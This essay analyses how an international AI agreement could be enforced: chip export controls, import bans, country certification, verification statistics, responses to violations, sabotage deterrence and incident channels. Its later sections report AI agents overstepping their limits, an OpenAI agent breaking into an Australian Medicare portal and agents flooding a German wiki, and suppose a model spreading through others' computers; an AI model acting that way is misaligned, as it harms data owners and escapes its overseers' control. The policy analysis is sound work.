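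Companies in countries outside the agreement can also undercut competitors that pay to comply. They keep the profit if a risky model works, but if it fails, people everywhere suffer the damage.

Research outside the agreement can also slowly weaken it, even if the researchers have few chips. The MIRI team expects the hardware held by non-parties to shrink as chips fail and become obsolete. If a country has 10,000 chips that it can't replace, and a tenth fail each year, it will have about 7,300 after three years. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, as in the earlier calculations, those 7,300 chips will be able to do what would have taken 197,000 at the start. Chip failure is therefore much too slow to solve the problem by itself.

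An isolated country would probably improve its methods more slowly than 3-fold a year, and the MIRI team thinks a rogue state with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That seems right for a small country, but less so for one with a large research community and free access to everyone else's papers.

### Withholding chips

The simplest remedy is to refuse to sell outsiders advanced chips or the machines that make them. It also has the most evidence behind it, because the United States has been trying it with China since October 2022.

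Those first controls restricted where chips could go, and Chinese companies responded partly by using chips that stayed in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. It did not say whether renting out time on a chip counted, and in practice a Chinese company could still rent the best chips when it could not buy them.

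Renting computing power was a large business. On ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

The Biden administration's last attempt to deal with this was a rule that divided the world into three groups. Close allies had almost unrestricted access to chips, and countries under arms embargoes had none. Dozens of others, including India, Israel and Poland, had national caps on chips, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 without enforcing it.

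### The American rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries based elsewhere also count if their ultimate parent is in one of those places.

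"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

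At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s can perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. But they could reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, in 39 days, and could pass the draft's limit on retraining existing models in four days. A limit of 750 H100s can slow down a company that wants to match the leaders, but it would do very little against someone retraining a published model.

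The rule anticipates several ways around it:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't simply split a large customer between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) expects companies to contest how this works.
- If a data centre starts serving a Chinese customer after it has received its chips, it needs a licence then. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one.
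- A middleman doesn't help, because the rule covers customers that train models for companies in restricted countries. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must assume the worst, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because the Bureau thinks too many chips go astray there. American companies are exempt if they report what they receive.

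The Bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. Malaysia had already begun to tighten its own rules. According to The Vanguard USA, the country's trade minister had said the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which an international inspectorate would also want to know.

This is the first rule so far that could directly restrict the hypothetical firm in Singapore that trains only for its own use. If the firm wants more advanced American chips, its supplier must apply for a licence, and Washington could attach conditions. If it already has enough chips and serves no restricted customer, the rule does not affect it. The rule would not restrict what an American company with a data centre next door could train, because it is meant to protect an American advantage rather than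 limit dangerous models.

The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and that it had supported a bill to bring such services under them. The Bureau now claims that supplying Chinese companies this way has been illegal since 2023, but a court may disagree. Governments drafting a treaty should state explicitly that renting a chip counts as having it.

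### China's response, and how much smuggling to expect

The Chinese government objected within a day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it did not say which. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. The truce that eased that dispute expires in January.

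The main difficulty in treating the American controls as a model is that they target China, which an agreement needs as a founding member. Each new control gives Beijing another reason to think that talk of safety is a cover for keeping China behind. The same tools would look different if the United States and China applied them together to countries outside the agreement. A joint version would have to restrict customers based in any non-party state and drop the exemption for American companies.

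Chips have also been smuggled past the controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock of advanced chips. By that measure, the controls kept most chips out, but a tenth of the smuggled chips, gathered in one place, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks.

China may be close to the hardest test of export controls. It has rich companies, an enormous electronics trade to hide shipments in, and neighbours that were legally importing the same chips. If China joined the agreement and policed its own dealers, a smaller country outside the agreement would find smuggling much harder. But that country might also need far fewer chips, and nobody has good evidence on whether export controls could stop a purchase of 100.

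### Import bans and the Montreal Protocol

Parties can also refuse to buy from outsiders. The MIRI Technical Governance Team recommends banning imports of AI services developed in non-party countries, mainly so that companies there can't undercut those that comply.

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol. It took effect in 1989, once 11 states with two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. From 1990, parties could not import those chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export to them either. The parties later extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country outside the Protocol could avoid these measures by showing that it followed the rules. Taiwan, which could not join, kept to the Protocol's limits. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

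Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade measures worked because they changed what each country wanted to do once enough others were in. A simple version of the argument runs like this. Suppose a country's AI-related trade is worth V, a share m of it is with members, and members and non-members don't trade with each other. Joining costs c and brings other benefits worth b. A country that stays out keeps (1 − m)V, and one that joins keeps mV + b − c. It does better to join if

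m > 1/2 + (c − b)/(2V)

With V = 10, c = 2 and no other benefits, the country joins once members account for more than 60% of its trade. If membership brings benefits worth 3, the threshold falls to 45%. Below the tipping point, a trade ban can do more harm than good, because a country that joins early loses most of its trade. If the United States and China both joined, most countries would probably be past that point from the start. If only one joined, the other's main trading partners would have good reason to stay out.

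However, AI services are harder to stop at a border than refrigerators. A government can order payment companies and cloud providers not to deal with a foreign AI firm, and the firm would then lose most of its business customers. But the government can't easily stop people from using the service through a VPN or downloading a model for free. An import ban also puts no pressure on a laboratory that doesn't sell anything.

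The Montreal Protocol required its parties to consider banning products made with the chemicals it controlled but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 the parties decided that this wasn't feasible because customs officers could not tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board. Software that a forbidden model helped to write would be just as hard to recognise.

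### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a broader version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international AI organisation would set minimum standards and certify states, not individual companies. To be certified, a state would need laws that met the standards and a regulator that enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country, and might also refuse to sell that country AI chips.

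Civil aviation already has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, and the United States does its own assessments. If a country's authority fails the US assessment, its airlines can't add flights to the United States, even if they are safe themselves.

Certification would give Singapore's government a reason to act against the hypothetical firm that has no customers. The Brussels effect does not reach that firm because it has no sales to lose. Certification would give every other exporter in Singapore something to lose, and they would quickly press the government to act. Singapore's exports are worth more than its annual GDP. The organisation would also need far fewer inspectors than if it had to check every developer itself.

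The proposal has serious gaps. It covers only civilian AI, so a state could be certified while its army trained a forbidden model. The ban on goods whose supply chains involve AI would face the circuit-board problem on a much larger scale, since almost any product might qualify. Members would probably have to settle for a short list of services and equipment. The organisation also seems very unlikely to withdraw certification from the United States or China, and if it did, other members seem very unlikely to give up trade with either. Certification seems best suited to medium-sized trading countries, which the two largest powers might otherwise have to pressure one at a time.

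World Trade Organization rules would limit how members used AI certification to restrict trade. In 1998 the organisation's appeals body ruled against an American import ban on shrimp caught without devices to protect turtles. It accepted the ban's aim but objected that the United States had negotiated with some countries and not others, and had insisted on its own method. After the United States became more flexible, the same body upheld the ban in 2001. AI certification would have a better chance of surviving a challenge if any country could apply on equal terms.

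### Making membership worth having

Threats alone would leave poor countries bearing a cost for a danger they did little to create. In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to pay for developing countries to switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

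To encourage countries to join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team would give members technical help and access to the coalition's data centres for useful work. Richer parties would pay part of the monitoring costs. This would appeal to governments that want AI for hospitals or farming and can't afford a large data centre, but not to those that want a military advantage.

If members share computing by shipping chips to a new member, that state could later leave the agreement and use the chips for AI development the agreement prohibits. Nuclear assistance has been diverted before. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to help neutralise its large clusters over 12 months, but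 a state that left in order to race ahead in AI development would have a strong reason to refuse.

Remote access avoids much of this danger. Renting computing power was a weakness in the American controls because nobody checked what the customers did. In a monitored data centre, the operator can check the work and cut off a member that breaks the rules, without having to recover any chips.

The recipient will see the same fact as a threat. A government that runs its hospitals on computers in Virginia or Guizhou can lose access to them in an unrelated dispute. The EU's long wait to test an Anthropic model under American export orders suggests this fear is reasonable even among allies. To make the offer credible, the agreement would need fixed allocations that no single country could suspend, and preferably data centres in several regions.

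### Obligations that follow people abroad

A state can regulate what its own citizens and companies do in a non-party country, though it can't make law for that country. The MIRI draft would make it illegal for them to fund, host, supervise, teach, equip or publish forbidden research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest.

In October 2022 the United States introduced a narrower rule of this kind, which required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping to develop or make advanced chips at certain Chinese plants. Within days, equipment companies were withdrawing American staff. The rule worked so quickly because most of those people had homes and careers in countries that could punish them.

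Someone who has decided to leave for good is harder to stop. Liang Mong-song, a senior engineer at TSMC, went to work for its Korean rival Samsung. A Taiwanese court barred him from working there until the end of 2015, and in 2017 he became joint head of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. All he took with him was decades of experience. An obligation on citizens also doesn't cover researchers born and trained in a non-party state.

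The MIRI team would therefore also pay former AI developers to do safer research. For much the same reason, the United States, the EU, Japan and Russia funded a centre in Moscow in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. Paying 1,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, about the price of 33,000 H100s. That seems cheap if it keeps most of them from moving to countries outside the agreement. The ban on teaching and publishing is more doubtful, because it would conflict with free speech protections in several likely member states and most of what a newcomer needs is already in print.

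### Published weights, know-how and home-made chips

If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, most of these measures come too late. In February 2023, Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum, and copies kept circulating even though Meta asked websites to take them down. When a developer publishes a model openly, no rule even forbids keeping a copy.

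Withholding chips still limits what a non-party can do with such a model. The MIRI team expects countries without many chips to be unable to run large models at a competitive cost. But an attacker doesn't have to serve millions of customers, and one standard server with eight H100s is enough to run a trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter. The model takes up about 500 gigabytes, and the server has 640 gigabytes of fast memory.

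The agreement therefore has to control the publication of model weights, and the decision on whether to allow it has to come before release. American policy has moved the other way. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule removed a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. That control had never applied to published weights. Several leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so an agreement without China could not deal with this problem even for new models.

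Know-how spreads in much the same way, but more slowly. A paper on cheaper training helps readers everywhere, including those in countries to which chips cannot legally be exported.

Most non-parties are a more distant danger as chipmakers. China, however, is trying to replicate every step of the supply chain, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced SMIC chip made without ASML's best machines. Almost no other non-party could do as much within a decade. If China stayed outside the agreement, it could also supply chips to the other non-parties.

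| Measure | Whom it would hold back | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips and equipment | Companies and states that need thousands of new chips | Owners of existing chips, small buyers, users of published weights |
| Limits on remote use | Companies renting large amounts of computing abroad | Customers below the limit or with well-hidden owners |
| Import bans | Companies that sell to members | State laboratories, internal projects, free downloads |
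| Certifying countries | Trading states and, through them, their firms | Military projects and very powerful states |
| Shared computing | Governments that want AI for civilian use | States seeking a military lead |
| Obligations on citizens | Researchers with ties at home | Local researchers and permanent emigrants |

The middle column does not include groups that intend mass harm. These measures affect such a group mainly by giving its host government a reason to look for it.

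### Whether withholding chips makes countries build their own

A common objection to export controls is that they lead the target country to build the chip industry they were meant to prevent. A country that can buy good chips has little reason to spend billions making worse ones until the supply is cut off. On this view, the controls since 2022 have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market and strong government support.

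China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the export controls. Its government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and named semiconductors as a priority in its industrial plan the following year. The controls probably increased this effort more than they caused it.

India's rocket programme gives some idea of how long a country may take to develop a technology it has been denied. In the early 1990s India agreed to buy liquid-hydrogen rocket engines from Russia, along with the technology to make them. The United States objected that the technology could help India build missiles, and in 1993 Russia withdrew it from the deal. This did lead India to develop its own engine, but that engine did not fly successfully until January 2014, about 20 years later.

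Whether withholding chips delays outside countries for long enough depends on how much time the agreement is meant to provide. If governments want a few years to improve safety methods, even a five-year delay would help a great deal. If they expect to need several decades, as the MIRI team thinks possible, withholding chips would not be enough on its own, and the most resentful countries would be the most determined to build their own supply. Those countries would also be outside the supply chain that inspectors rely on to track chips. Members should therefore offer supervised access first, and withhold chips from countries that refuse it.

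### Whether two countries would be running it for everyone

Under the MIRI draft, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement. Other countries would have to accept limits on their scientists and companies from the two governments whose own companies caused most of the concern. Some may refuse to join for that reason, and India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that this kind of objection can last for decades.

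Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can change the rules quickly and could later admit states with particular power over AI development. They could add that the comparison with the nuclear treaty is only partly fair, because the draft's limit on training would apply to American and Chinese developers too.

Applying the same limit to everyone does not give other countries a say in changing it, though each reduction would bring more of their universities and companies under monitoring. The countries that signed the September call, particularly the Netherlands, have some bargaining power. They could make their cooperation on chip equipment and trade conditional on seats on the council and a vote whenever it changes a limit. This would slow decisions, so the agreement might let the United States and China make emergency changes that last 30 days and require a wider vote to keep them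 longer.

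## Deciding what to do about a suspected violation

Suppose a power meter at a declared data centre records a pattern that looks like an unreported training run. The operator might be cheating, or a technician might have been testing new cooling pumps. A case like this could go through six steps: an alarm, a request for an explanation, a second check, a finding, a response, and a way back into compliance. Most alarms will be false, so most cases should end with the explanation or the second check.

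### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agreement covers 200 sites and two of them are violating it. A check that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites would flag, on average, 1.8 violators and 9.9 of the 198 compliant sites, so only about 15% of the flagged sites would be violators.

The check is fairly accurate, but honest sites outnumber violators 99 to 1. An alarm is 18 times as likely at a violating site as at an honest one (90% divided by 5%), so it changes the odds of a violation from 1:99 to 18:99. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds become 324:99, a probability of about 77%. A third such alarm would raise the probability to 98%.

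Prior evidence also matters. If an informant has already convinced the parties that there is a one-in-three chance a site is cheating, a single alarm raises that to 90%.

Requiring more alarms before inspectors act lets more violators escape. If inspectors wait for two alarms instead of one, they catch 81% of violators instead of 90%, and there is a 34% chance that at least one of the two violators escapes. If they wait for three, that chance rises to 47%.

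These figures assume that the two checks make mistakes independently. If an honest site's cooling pumps switch on and off in the rhythm of a training run, a second team reading the same meter will see the same rhythm. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms instead of 5%, only about 25% of the sites that fail both checks are violators. The second check will also tend to miss the same violators as the first, since a disguise that works against one power meter will probably work against another.

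The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence from the first. If power monitoring raised the alarm, for example, the second check could re-run samples of the computing work. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could be combined in several ways. Different people should also carry out the second check. If American analysts raised the alarm about a Chinese site, the Chinese government would not regard a second American agency as independent.

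### How sure the parties need to be

The certainty needed before acting depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of acting against an honest site and L the cost of leaving a violator alone. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above

C / (C + L)

If missing a violator does 50 times as much harm as pausing a site for a week, a pause is justified once the probability of a violation exceeds about 2%, and a single alarm is enough to reach that. If bombing an honest site would be ten times as bad as missing a violator, bombing is justified only above 91%, and two alarms are not enough.

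An early pause matters because a site with 10,000 H100s could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days. An operator that kept training while it prepared its explanation could finish the run. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing the whole site for a week would cost about $3.4 million. The parties could pause only the jobs that inspectors can't account for and compensate honest operators from a common fund.

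A site that passes the second check still has about a 1.9% chance of being in violation, nearly twice the original 1%. Inspectors could reasonably visit it a little more often for a year without treating its owner as guilty.

### Who decides, and who can block the decision

| Step | Who could decide | How someone could block or abuse it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Inspectors or any party | A rival makes baseless accusations to cause pauses | Require evidence and charge for repeated baseless claims |
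| Explanation | The developer and its government | They delay or claim military secrecy | Set a deadline and count silence as a breach |
| Second check | The head of the inspectorate | The host government refuses visas or access | Let the check proceed unless a large majority stops it |
| Finding | A technical panel | The accused state or an ally vetoes it | Give neither a veto |
| Response | A council of states | Members veto it or protect their own trade | Agree some penalties in advance |
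| Way back | Inspectors certify and the council confirms | A rival keeps penalties in place for its own benefit | Write down the conditions for lifting them |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a version of the third remedy. A party can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But by 2025 no party had requested one. An accusation damages relations, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. An AI inspectorate should therefore be able to start a second check itself, without waiting for one government to accuse another.

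Vetoes are a larger problem at the next two steps. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. The following June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible. After that, Russia could no longer prevent investigators from naming a culprit, though it could still block UN sanctions.

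An AI agreement could separate facts from penalties in the same way. If the United States and China could each veto a finding, nobody could formally establish that either had cheated. But neither is likely to join without some veto, so a tolerable compromise would let them veto collective penalties but not checks or findings. The other parties would then at least learn that a powerful member was cheating, which conditional compliers need to know. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a state specially affected by a material breach may also suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

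### Matching the response to the developer

The parties should base their response on which of the seven kinds of developer they are probably dealing with. If a laboratory lost control of a test because its staff did not know how to isolate it, outside specialists can help repair the system, and inspectors can suspend similar tests until the repair works. If a careful company misread the rule, it should correct its declaration, and the parties should clarify the rule's wording.

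A company that cheats for money should expect to lose more than it gains. If the violation was worth €450 million and inspectors catch 90% of violators, the fine has to exceed €500 million. If they require two alarms and so catch only 81%, it has to exceed about €556 million. For a rich company, losing its licence to operate large clusters may be a stronger deterrent. An objector that openly breaks the rule should lose its licence too, but it should also get a hearing on whether the rule is fair.

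If a state runs the laboratory, the other parties have to act against the state. They could suspend its vote, stop its chip supplies, and apply the trade pressure they use on non-parties. If a group is planning mass murder, the host government should skip the gradual steps, arrest the members, and seize their hardware.

Some cases leave no time for this sorting. If a model is spreading through other people's computers, the operator or host government should cut the power and isolate the network first. An independent panel could review the decision within a few days.

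### What happens when the parties misjudge the motive

During the Cold War, some Western officials and scientists made opposite mistakes about two suspected breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. In 1981, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia. The evidence included yellow spots on leaves, but scientists later found that many of the samples were bee droppings.

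If the parties treat an error as cheating, honest developers learn to hide their mistakes, and rivals may abandon the agreement over a violation that never happened. But a developer that is cheating has good reason to pretend to be incompetent, because it gains time and perhaps technical help if the parties treat its cheating as an error.

One way to tell a cheating developer from an honest but incompetent one is to offer help on conditions that the honest developer could accept but a cheat would find hard to accept without exposing itself, such as outside engineers on site and full access to the logs. The test isn't perfect, because an honest company may also refuse, in order to protect its trade secrets. After several similar failures, the motive matters less, because a developer that repeatedly can't control its tests shouldn't be running them.

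The parties also need to treat friends and rivals alike. In 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. It reported Iran in 2006, after Iran had concealed a much larger programme for nearly two decades. The differences in scale and openness can justify treating the two countries differently, but Iran could also point out that South Korea was an American ally. Criteria written before a case arises would weaken that complaint.

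### Returning to compliance

A violator has little reason to stop if stopping won't end its punishment. In 1995, Russia warned the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. They supported international funding for its factories, but made the money conditional on regular reports and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the restrictions, but it accepted the money and stopped producing CFCs in 2000.

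An AI developer might return to compliance by handing over its records, putting its chips back under monitoring, and accepting extra inspections for two years. If it had a forbidden model, it couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would therefore have to concentrate on the hardware that could run or retrain a remaining copy, and a full return to normal would take longer than if the developer had only failed to submit a declaration.

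### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose that governments first respond to a dangerous project with diplomacy and sanctions. If these fail, Article XII of their draft allows "Protective Actions" against parties or non-parties, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military strikes to disable or destroy hardware. The draft requires credible evidence, treats force as a last resort, and forbids using it as a pretext to take territory or change a government. Parties also agree not to retaliate against a justified action. A separate dispute process is meant to keep Protective Actions rare.

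Scher and colleagues reason that the nuclear treaty can survive a new nuclear state, but a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right, L in the formula above is enormous, and even a weak suspicion could justify a drastic response. But C can be enormous too, because a strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. A less drastic measure, such as cutting a site's power, might achieve most of what a strike would.

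Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to bring in or suppress other developers. This reduces the danger of war if the target is a weak and isolated state. It helps little if the United States or China suspects the other, which is the case most likely to end in a major war.

Misjudgement is just as serious. In the invented example, nearly one in four strikes launched after two alarms would hit an honest site. More checks would reduce that share but take time. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and reach 10^26 in a month. Force would usually come too late to prevent the first breach of the draft's limit, though it might interrupt a much larger run.

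Using force against a suspected violator may also be illegitimate. The UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and training a model is not obviously an armed attack. States can consent in advance to intervention on their own territory, as members of the African Union did for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Such consent is a reasonable basis for intervening against parties to the agreement, but a non-party has not given it, and its government will probably see a strike by two AI superpowers as an attempt to protect their lead.

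The draft would be safer if it required the host government to cut power first and required states outside the dispute to confirm the evidence before anyone used force. This would make action slower, and probably impossible against a great power. Given the risk of war, these drawbacks seem worth accepting unless harm is only hours away.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state aggressively tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. Because each state expects this, none should try. To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks, Schmidt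 and Wang suggest making the likely steps clear in advance, building data centres away from cities, and being more open about what happens inside them.

The proposal has an advantage over a treaty because it could deter a hostile or secretive state that never intended to keep a promise. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, while a state that wants to stop a training run has to act beforehand, on an uncertain estimate of a rival's progress and intentions. States would also have to agree on what counts as an attempt at dominance, when ordinary commercial progress could look like one.

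Sabotage can also drive a project into hiding. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed would help Iraq build a nuclear weapon. Iraq then greatly expanded its secret work, which became the enrichment programme that inspectors later missed. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. Supporters of sabotage can reply that even a short delay is useful and that the largest data centres are hard to move underground, but a site with 1,000 chips is much easier to hide because it can look like a hospital from outside.

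Sabotage can also undermine inspection. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Regular sabotage would also make accidents more dangerous. If a fire stopped a Chinese training run a week after the United States complained about it, China might retaliate for an attack that never happened. Sabotage may remain a background threat whatever a treaty says, but a compliance mechanism that depended on it would lose much of the information it needed.

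### A state that leaves: North Korea

North Korea tested nearly every step of this process. In 1992, seven years after it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors analysed samples from its plant at Yongbyon and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and, in March 1993, gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. The agency's board found North Korea in breach, but the Security Council only urged it to reconsider.

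North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice ran out. In 1994 the United States considered bombing Yongbyon, which might have started a war that killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. Instead it negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

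China and Russia opposed action against North Korea in the Security Council, which imposed sanctions for the nuclear programme only in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. Detection and verification had worked, and the 1994 deal delayed the programme by several years. The response failed because China feared the collapse of the North Korean state more than its bomb, and because the threat to Seoul made military action unattractive.

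Parties to an AI agreement would have less time to respond to a withdrawal. North Korea's first nuclear test came almost four years after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a state that left an AI agreement with 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under ten months. Even three months' notice would be useless if the state could train during it. A state that gives notice should therefore have to stop large training runs immediately and admit inspectors to the sites holding its chips, and any investigation already under way should continue.

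No treaty clause can force a departing state to cooperate. The other parties could agree beforehand to stop supplying chips, parts and remote computing on the day inspectors lose access, without another vote. That would slow a state that depends on those supplies. A state with its own chip industry and nuclear weapons could probably leave with only economic losses.

### The US–China incident channel

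Many serious incidents will involve no intended violation. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel, which could help with these incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the channel in almost the same words, but neither quoted passage defines an incident.

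Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the United States and China would use a channel to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump announced after meeting Xi in Shenzhen that the two would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

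The choice of trigger matters a lot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. Paul Triolo's suggested trigger could include an AI agent breaking into any system in either country. That would give earlier warnings, but perhaps so many that officials would stop reading them carefully. Two levels would work better. Technical staff would exchange routine reports, and the most serious cases would go straight to political leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would send incidents affecting nuclear command systems to the leaders quickly.

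Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that an American company hasn't reported. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

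### How long Australia waited to hear about a breach

Australia's experience shows how a warning can stall even between friendly countries. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

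| Stage | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From the record to OpenAI's email to Australia | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for public tips, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed it for almost 36 hours. Australia's AI Safety Institute and its cybersecurity coordinator also waited nine days.

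Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had learned it was better to send even partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written.

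OpenAI also delayed disclosing that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Outside researchers described the posts in a September report. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported that OpenAI had known for weeks but kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and promised to publish a framework.

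A reporting deadline would have shortened the second stage of the Australian delay but not the first, because OpenAI couldn't report a breach it hadn't noticed. Better logs and monitoring might have shortened the first stage. A single government contact point, staffed at all hours, could have removed most of the third.

### Reporting duties like those for disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, offer a workable model for the deadline. A government has 48 hours to assess a reported outbreak and, if it meets the criteria, another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a notification. For most others, officials ask whether:

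- the effect on public health is serious
- the event is unusual or unexpected
- there is a significant risk of international spread
- there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify.

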